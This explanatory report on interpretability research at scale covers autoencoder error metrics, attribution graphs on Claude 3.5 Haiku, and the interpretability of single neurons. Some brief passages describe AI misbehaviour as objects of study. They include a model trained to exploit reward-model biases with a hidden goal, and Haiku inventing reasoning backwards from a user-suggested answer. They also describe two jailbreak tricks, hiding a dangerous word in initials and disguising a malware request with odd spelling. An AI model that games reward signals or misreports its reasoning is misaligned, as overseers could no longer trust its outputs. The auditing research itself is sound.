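| Model | Variance in the largest direction | Total unexplained | Content unexplained | Rise in loss |
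|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% | 0.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.12 |

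Comparisons between models can reverse as a result. Qwen2.5-7B has the best autoencoder in the table by total error but the worst by content. Gemma-2-9B, which has the worst by total error, is in the middle by content.

The autoencoders themselves cause part of the problem. On tokens with massive activations, the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder used about 63 of its 64 active features to reconstruct the dominant direction. When Delisle and Tan removed this direction before training and added it back to the output, the content error fell by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of the missing content has some other cause.

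How much the distortion affects published results depends on how researchers prepared the activations. Gao and colleagues scaled every activation to the same length, which prevents a few huge ones from dominating. For their GPT-2 small autoencoders, the content error is 1.03 times the total error with this scaling and 10.9 times without it. They prepared GPT-4's activations the same way, so their scaling law is probably sound in this respect. The Gemma Scope autoencoders that Engels and colleagues studied are also largely unaffected.

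Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Sonnet's activations by one constant, which leaves any massive activations as dominant as before. They don't report how much of the variance lies in the largest direction. If it were half, and the autoencoder reconstructed that half perfectly, the 35% of variance left unexplained overall would be 70% of the variance in the other directions. The 65% explained for Sonnet therefore can't be compared directly with the figures for GPT-4.

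### Whether the unexplained share grows with model size

The evidence that autoencoders explain less of larger models is strongest for dictionaries of a fixed size, which Gao and colleagues tested on a series of models that included GPT-4. In practice, however, researchers have enlarged the dictionary faster than the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* concentrated on dictionaries with 8 features per dimension. A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimates that the Sonnet dictionaries had between 83 and 2,833, assuming that Sonnet's residual stream is as wide as GPT-3's.

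The evidence on dictionaries that grow in proportion to the residual stream comes from much smaller models. Delisle and Tan found that content error in Pythia rose from 11% to 28% as the models grew from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Total error was lower in the largest model than in the smallest, so the usual score would have hidden this trend.

But the experiment may exaggerate the growth. The limit of 64 active features was the same for the smallest and largest Pythia models, although the largest has a residual stream eight times as wide. The amount of training data was also the same, although the largest dictionary had eight times as many features. In Gemma 2, content error hardly changed between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The effect on predictions also did not follow content error. In Pythia, the rise in loss shrank as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters but was largest at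 6.9 billion.

A constant ratio may also be the wrong basis for comparison. The LessWrong post cites theory and experiments suggesting that the amount of knowledge a model can store grows with the square of the residual stream's width. If so, doubling the width would require four times as many features, but a constant ratio would provide only twice as many. Hatua and colleagues found that the larger models in their unlearning experiments gained more from a higher ratio, although they did not measure unexplained variance.

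The fits cover one layer of a GPT-4 model and six layers of Gemma 2. They make it likely that large models have an error floor at practical dictionary sizes, but they don't show whether that floor rises as models grow. If it stays the same, laboratories can offset the growth in error with larger dictionaries, though these will take steeply increasing amounts of compute to train. If it rises, even the largest dictionaries that laboratories can practically train will leave a growing share of each model unexplained.

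## Can attribution graphs trace how a production model reaches an answer?

An attribution graph shows, for a single prompt, which features activated which others and which raised the logit of the model's answer. A sparse autoencoder only lists the features that are active at one layer, without showing how they combine to produce the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the graph method on an 18-layer research model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The graphs revealed intermediate steps in Haiku that experiments on the model itself then supported, but on most prompts the graphs gave no satisfying account of how it reached its answer.

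### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are hard to use for tracing because MLPs lie between the features of different layers. An MLP contains thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature on a later one depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output as a sum of a few features, whereas an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its own input.

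*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. The paper also used transcoders to study how GPT-2 small, when completing a span of years, chooses an end year later than the start year.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If x is the residual stream at layer l, the feature strengths a and the predicted MLP output ŷ are:

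a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + … + D_(l→l) a_l

E_l is the encoder for layer l, and D_(k→l) holds the directions that features from layer k write to layer l. Training minimises the squared error of ŷ, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

This design shortens the graphs. Models often strengthen the same information at many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new feature at each of those layers. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features at layer 1. In one pair of graphs for an analogy about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one.

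A shorter path can also be wrong. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, even though it may occur in the model. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it adds at most a fixed amount λ for each active feature, however many layers the feature writes to. A single feature can therefore incur a smaller penalty than the chain it replaces.

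### From a transcoder to a graph

A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP output. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers excluded the easiest cases by choosing prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors at one layer change the input to the next, so they can accumulate.

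To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which differs in two ways:

- It fixes the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that transformers apply to the residual stream, at their values in the original model's run.
- It adds the transcoder's error back in at each layer and token. The graph shows these corrections as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own.

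The local model's output matches the original's exactly only because the corrections force it to. The local model may still compute that output by different steps.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The graph's edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value:

edge = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of the source, and w(s→t) is the sum over all routes from s to t through the residual stream and attention heads that don't pass through other features. The edges into a feature sum to its input, which determines whether it is active.

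Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming a capital and 0.8 from an error node. Texas then supplies 50% of the total input of 4.0, naming a capital 30% and the error 20%. To calculate a node's influence on the answer, the researchers multiply these shares along each path to the output and add up the paths. If the "Austin" feature supplies 60% of the input to the answer's logit, the Texas feature's influence along that path is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The calculation ignores the sign of each edge, so it shows how important a node is but not whether it promotes or suppresses the answer.

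Two scores use these shares to measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the share of inputs that don't come from error nodes, with more weight on inputs to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of total influence on the output that starts at the prompt instead of at an error node. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step of a chain, completeness is 0.80 whatever the chain's length, but the replacement score falls from 0.64 (0.8²) over two steps to 0.41 (0.8⁴) over four.

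That difference helps to explain why cross-layer transcoders improve the replacement score much more than the completeness score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph's replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. The completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78.

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Pruning discards part of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, counting pruned nodes as errors, while the default setting left 55 nodes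 and a completeness of 0.70.

Next, the researchers group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand, because feature splitting can spread one role across several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Grouping makes the graph readable but depends on judgement, and none of the automatic methods they tried could replace manual grouping.

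In the last step, the researchers test the graph on the original model. They change the strength of a group of features, often to a negative multiple of its usual value, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. The procedure almost guarantees the predicted effect on a feature's direct neighbours, because it fixes the attention patterns and the edges describe linear effects. The informative results are therefore the effects further along the chain, especially on the model's answer.

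### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million features. Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. They investigated as follows:

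1. They computed the graph for the output "Austin" and read the texts that activate its main features. They grouped these features under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".
2. They traced the edges. "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "Austin", directly and through "say Austin".
3. They suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals.
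4. They made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been.
5. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence that Haiku uses a representation of the state as an intermediate step. If Haiku had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not produce the new state's capital. But the graph also contains direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut. Swapping in places that aren't US states sometimes required stronger activation, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that those features fit the circuit less naturally.

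### Other findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" as the first line of a rhyming poem, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features on the line break changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, but the same kind of intervention on later tokens had no effect.

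Lindsey and colleagues also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

For 36 + 59, the graph shows parallel paths. One estimates the sum as near 92, while another works out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, and when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both answers keep the tens digit but change the last one. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, not the method in the graph.

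The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. For example, it fires in citations of a journal whose publication year equals 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing it with the feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A single graph can't show this reuse, which the researchers noticed by reading other texts that activate the feature.

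This method of addition differs from the one Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer network, which represents numbers as rotations. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Kantamneni and Tegmark found number representations in language models that are consistent with rotation, and Ameisen and colleagues, who cite that work, suggest that the transcoder's features show high- and low-precision versions of the same method.

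In a study of hallucination, Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku declines by default to answer questions. Features for being unable to answer are active at the start of its replies, and features for familiar people or known answers suppress them. Haiku answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it has no record of Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a sport anyway. The same features were weakly active when it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write, perhaps because his name was familiar. The circuit is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

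Another study compared Haiku's written reasoning with its attribution graphs. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. Another problem asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, and the user had suggested a final answer of 4. The graph showed it working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get the cosine of 0.8 that it reported. Changing the suggested answer changed the written reasoning to match. These prompts were artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find.

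They also examined a model that colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the 100 when the same text appeared without the conversation format. One of the biases favours poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But this test was easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew about the hidden goal and the transcoder's training data included documents describing the biases.

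### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Haiku. The published cases are successes, and even these describe only a small fraction of the mechanism.

The largest gap in attribution graphs is attention. A graph shows what information a head moved between tokens but not why the head attended to one token instead of another. It therefore can't explain induction, the best-understood mechanism in small transformers. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku's graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the next "Sally", but not why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this.

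Multiple-choice questions cause the same difficulty. When Haiku correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but did not show how the model determined that B was right. Lieberum and colleagues had learned more about this kind of selection in Chinchilla 70B by studying individual attention heads, although they did not establish how the model determines the right answer either.

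The result of an experiment can even reverse depending on whether attention patterns are held fixed. In one test, a user hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words and asked how to make the thing it named. Haiku spelled out the word, began to comply and then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that features for a new sentence helped trigger the refusal. Switching off these features while attention patterns were fixed mostly led the model to refuse more directly, but when attention was free to change, the model continued to comply.

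Tracing fails on other prompts because the transcoder reconstructs them badly. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive, as in the hallucination circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features in that circuit by comparing questions about known and unknown people.

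When a graph consists mostly of features, its predictions are moderately accurate. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the MLP outputs better but matched the direction of the effects slightly worse and their size clearly worse, so lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a more faithful account of the mechanism.

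### The 18-layer model and Haiku compared

Because Ameisen and colleagues used the same method on both models, their results allow a direct comparison between a small model and a production one:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train it | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
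| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Accuracy on two-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% |

Coverage, measured by reconstruction error, was lower in Haiku than in the smaller model. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features, more than twice as many active features and about five times as much training data, yet it failed to reconstruct nearly twice the share of the MLP outputs. The error decreased with dictionary size in both models, so a larger transcoder would probably have narrowed the gap.

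The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Without Haiku's parameter count, nobody outside Anthropic can say how large its dictionary was relative to the model. The 18-layer model had only been through pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, while Haiku had also been finetuned into an assistant. Haiku's transcoder was trained on both pretraining and finetuning data.

A higher reconstruction error doesn't necessarily make a graph worse, because some errors hardly affect the answer. Comparing replacement and completeness scores would show whether Haiku's graphs are worse, but Ameisen and colleagues reported average scores only for the 18-layer model. The 50% next-token agreement also applies only to the small model, and the estimate of a quarter of prompts applies only to Haiku. The evidence therefore shows that the transcoder captured less of the larger model's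 activations, but not whether it could explain a larger or smaller share of answers.

The findings from the smaller model carried over to Haiku, and in some respects Haiku's features were easier to understand, even though the transcoder missed more of its activity. Both models add numbers with similar families of features, which are more precise in Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku's graph to illustrate the method because the patterns were clearer there. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs in English, French and Chinese with those active on their translations, and found more overlap in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

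### Replications and extensions

Outside researchers have rebuilt the method for open models. *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review by several research groups published on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, describes two independent libraries. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship wrote Circuit Tracer, and the non-profit EleutherAI wrote Attribute. Circuit Tracer first supported Gemma-2-2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and later Qwen3-4B. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (*Circuit-Tracer*, 2025) connected it to Neuronpedia, where people can make graphs without writing code.

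The company Goodfire replicated the method on a simple mechanism. It concluded that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure with little guidance, but it saw hints that they break computations down differently from other sparse methods. These hints fit the concern that a transcoder may use shortcuts the model doesn't.

Anthropic's researchers have worked on the same weaknesses, including in three studies from July 2025 listed on their *Transformer Circuits Thread*. One uses a toy model to examine how transcoders become unfaithful, and another tries an alternative design called a sparse mixture of linear transforms. The third explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to attribution graphs.

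The attention method breaks down the score that measures how well one token's query matches another's key. If each token's activation is a sum of features, this score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. For the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally", an important pair might be "the current word is Aunt" and "the previous word was Aunt". This could fill the gap in the induction example, but it makes the graphs much larger. With 200 active features at each token, there are 40,000 pairs per head for those two tokens alone.

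The largest open model with reported attribution graphs is Llama-70B, studied by Uddin and colleagues. Their method differs from the Haiku study's, so the work isn't a replication. They call their dictionaries cross-layer transcoders, but their training formula reconstructs the residual stream from itself, as a sparse autoencoder does, and adds a term that predicts the next layer's features. The graphs' edges therefore depend on gradients through the original MLPs, which give only a local approximation. They trained on 100 million tokens, less than 1% of the amount used for Haiku. The paper also gives inconsistent ranges for how similar circuits are across models, 0.38 to 0.82 in one place and 52% to 82% in another. Circuit Tracer provides stronger evidence from open models, but the largest model in Neuronpedia's account of it has 4 billion parameters, about 1/700 of Kimi K3's total.

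## Are single neurons easier to read in large models than in small ones?

Neurons in current language models are easier to interpret than most researchers believed in 2023. Several papers from 2026 support this with experiments on models of 8 to 35 billion parameters. These results don't show that neurons become easier to interpret as models grow, because models have changed in much more than size since 2023, and the tools have changed too. The few studies that apply the same method to models of different sizes have had mixed results.

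### Why researchers turned away from neurons

Neurons are the obvious unit to study because the model already computes a number for each one, so researchers don't have to train a second network to find them. Early work on image models found many neurons that matched recognisable concepts, but the exceptions had more influence on the field. The best-known exception was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

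Many researchers attributed such polysemantic neurons to superposition, which is only one possible cause, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network with two neurons stores two features in perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the neurons' axes. Each feature then activates both neurons, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because each feature has its own dimension.

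In 2022, researchers at Anthropic wrote in "Toy Models of Superposition" that interpretable neurons seemed especially rare in language models. A year later, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 for interpretability.

### Explanation scores and model size

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI tried to rate neurons automatically in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Their method, which they applied mainly to GPT-2 XL, has three steps:

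1. Show GPT-4 some texts that activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and ask it for a short explanation.
2. Give GPT-4 the explanation and other texts, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the explanation score.

A score of 1 means the predictions match the neuron's behaviour perfectly, up to a change of scale, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. If a neuron fires rarely and has two equally common meanings, an explanation that captures one perfectly and misses the other will score about 0.71 (1/√2). With ten such meanings, a perfect explanation of one would score about 0.32 (1/√10).

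Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable even by the most generous measure. The method for explaining neurons also worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers were harder to explain.

A low score can mean that no short description fits the neuron, or that one does but GPT-4 failed to find it. The fall in scores is therefore weak evidence that neurons become less interpretable as models grow.

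*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) tested how well people could interpret individual units in nine image models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then had to recognise which new image would activate it strongly. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units. Neither larger models nor models trained on more data were easier to interpret. None was easier than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old, and the newest models seemed harder.

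*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features before, but often not on equal terms. An MLP computes the activations of its neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them into an output vector as wide as the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier circuit studies had used the dimensions of this output as the baseline instead of the neuron activations. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages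 features to line up with neurons, but nothing similar encourages them to line up with the output dimensions.

When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, circuits became about 100 times smaller. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. In "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms.

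In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb when the other neurons were fixed at their averages. Ablating only these neurons removed almost all of that preference. Equally faithful circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

A better estimate of each neuron's effect also contributed to this result. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients between two activations and took ten backward passes here. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which treats each nonlinear operation as a linear one that gives the same output on the current prompt, so it needs only one backward pass. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

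The researchers then repeated Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tracing identified 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into groups like those of Haiku's features, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

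The individual neurons match these labels only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". The 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those the tracing found. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their experiments show that neurons can replace learned features in circuits without reconstruction error, but the largest model they tested had only 9 billion parameters.

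### The argument that neurons were never tangled

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the original evidence for polysemanticity. The cat-and-car neuron, for example, responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay.

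InceptionV1 had many confusing neurons in its last layer. Cammarata attributes them to design problems that overloaded the later layers, and to weak interpretability tools that made those layers seem less coherent than they were. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and judged it broadly interpretable at every size. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

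That agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that size alone has little effect. The findings on architecture are harder to reconcile, because they found the newest image models harder to interpret than InceptionV1, while Cammarata found that architectural improvements helped. The newest models may have changed in ways that Cammarata's network did not. The evidence also differs in quality, since Zimmermann and colleagues measured how well people predicted a unit's response, whereas Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

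Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to neurons' meanings spreading to related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

The essay's best-known estimate concerns Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately and estimates that:

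- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2 to 4% are not yet understood

The share of poles with one job is higher than the share of neurons with one job. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons (0.9²) have one job at each pole. Even in those neurons, the positive and negative poles may have different jobs.

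The 90% therefore can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023 or with the median score of 0 for the one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues rated whole neurons using examples across the full range of activation strengths, while the estimate for Qwen3-32B depends mostly on strong activations. The models, the tools and the standard for success also changed. Any of these differences could account for much of the improvement, so the figures don't show that increasing model size made neurons easier to interpret.

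Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but the detailed measurements Goodfire published in November come from a much smaller model.

### Measurements on a 35-billion-parameter model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide those measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They tested three properties of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters.

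The first property is sparsity. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on how one measures it. In a discussion of sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) argued for converting a rise in loss into lost training compute, as Gao and colleagues had done for GPT-4, and Leo Gao agreed. Under the formula in the earlier GPT-4 example, a 2.9% rise is equivalent to training with about 56% of the compute if all the loss is reducible, or about 32% if only half of it is.

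Both figures are much better than the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, even though Tigges and colleagues removed neurons in every layer while the autoencoder replaced activations in only one. But the comparison favours the neurons, because removing MLP neurons leaves the attention heads intact, while an error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far.

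The second property is how many functions each neuron has. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons it affected, rather than sorting activations only by the topic of the text. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, though they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

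The third is whether a short description predicts what a neuron does. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Detection: a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token where the neuron is strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
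- Synthesis: a model wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection result is less impressive for neurons that fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Random text also contains few near misses, so a description that is too broad, like the "stop" explanation that Gao and colleagues criticised, would still score well. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation and synthesis tests.

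### What a neuron adds to the model's output

A neuron's meaning can also look simpler when judged by its effects than by what activates it. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and its activation determines how much of that vector, or of its opposite, the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for an Anthropic fellowship programme, studies these vectors.

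One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it contributes the token "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper), so it seems polysemantic only when judged by the texts that activate it. An automatic description of those texts doesn't mention John.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also tested two other objections to studying neurons:

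- Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When the researchers moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.
- Facts seem to be spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

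In a second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for practical tasks without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing the neurons of a finetuned model with those of its original version also helped an auditor find behaviours that the finetuning had hidden.

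### Why both sides can cite the same trend

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct test of the effect of model size. It is a little-known group's first LessWrong post, and it had no comments when it appeared among the site's new posts in late November. Its measurements therefore warrant some caution, although the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

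The group reversed Tigges and colleagues' sparsity test. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

The smallest and largest Gemma 3 models show the pattern:

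| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the model | About 37,000 | About 1.33 million | × 36 |
| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | × 0.57 |
| Number needed per token | About 14,000 | About 286,000 | × 20.5 |

The number needed is the share multiplied by the total. The share fell by less than half while the total grew 36-fold, so the number rose about 20-fold. The group found the same combination, a falling share and a rising number, in all four dense families:

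| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | × 100 | 14,000 to 286,000 | × 20.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | × 23 | 31,000 to 187,000 | × 6.1 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | × 7 | 45,000 to 105,000 | × 2.3 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | × 4 | 121,000 to 170,000 | × 1.4 |

The falling share suggests that a typical neuron is easier to describe in a large model, because a neuron that matters on fewer tokens has fewer cases for a description to cover. The whole computation may still be harder to describe, since the rising number means that a full account of one prediction involves more neurons.

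Neither figure shows how many neurons a researcher needs to explain a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit needed about 200 because it only had to account for the choice between two verb forms. The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 27B have to preserve everything that affects the model's prediction, including grammar, topic and style.

The 2.9% limit also allows a smaller absolute rise in loss for larger models, because their loss is lower. The allowed rise is 0.087 nats at a loss of 3.0, but only 0.058 at a loss of 2.0. Part of the increase in neurons may therefore come from this stricter absolute limit. But the better model also has less reducible loss, so the same percentage may correspond to a larger cut in training compute.

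### How much the expert router contributes

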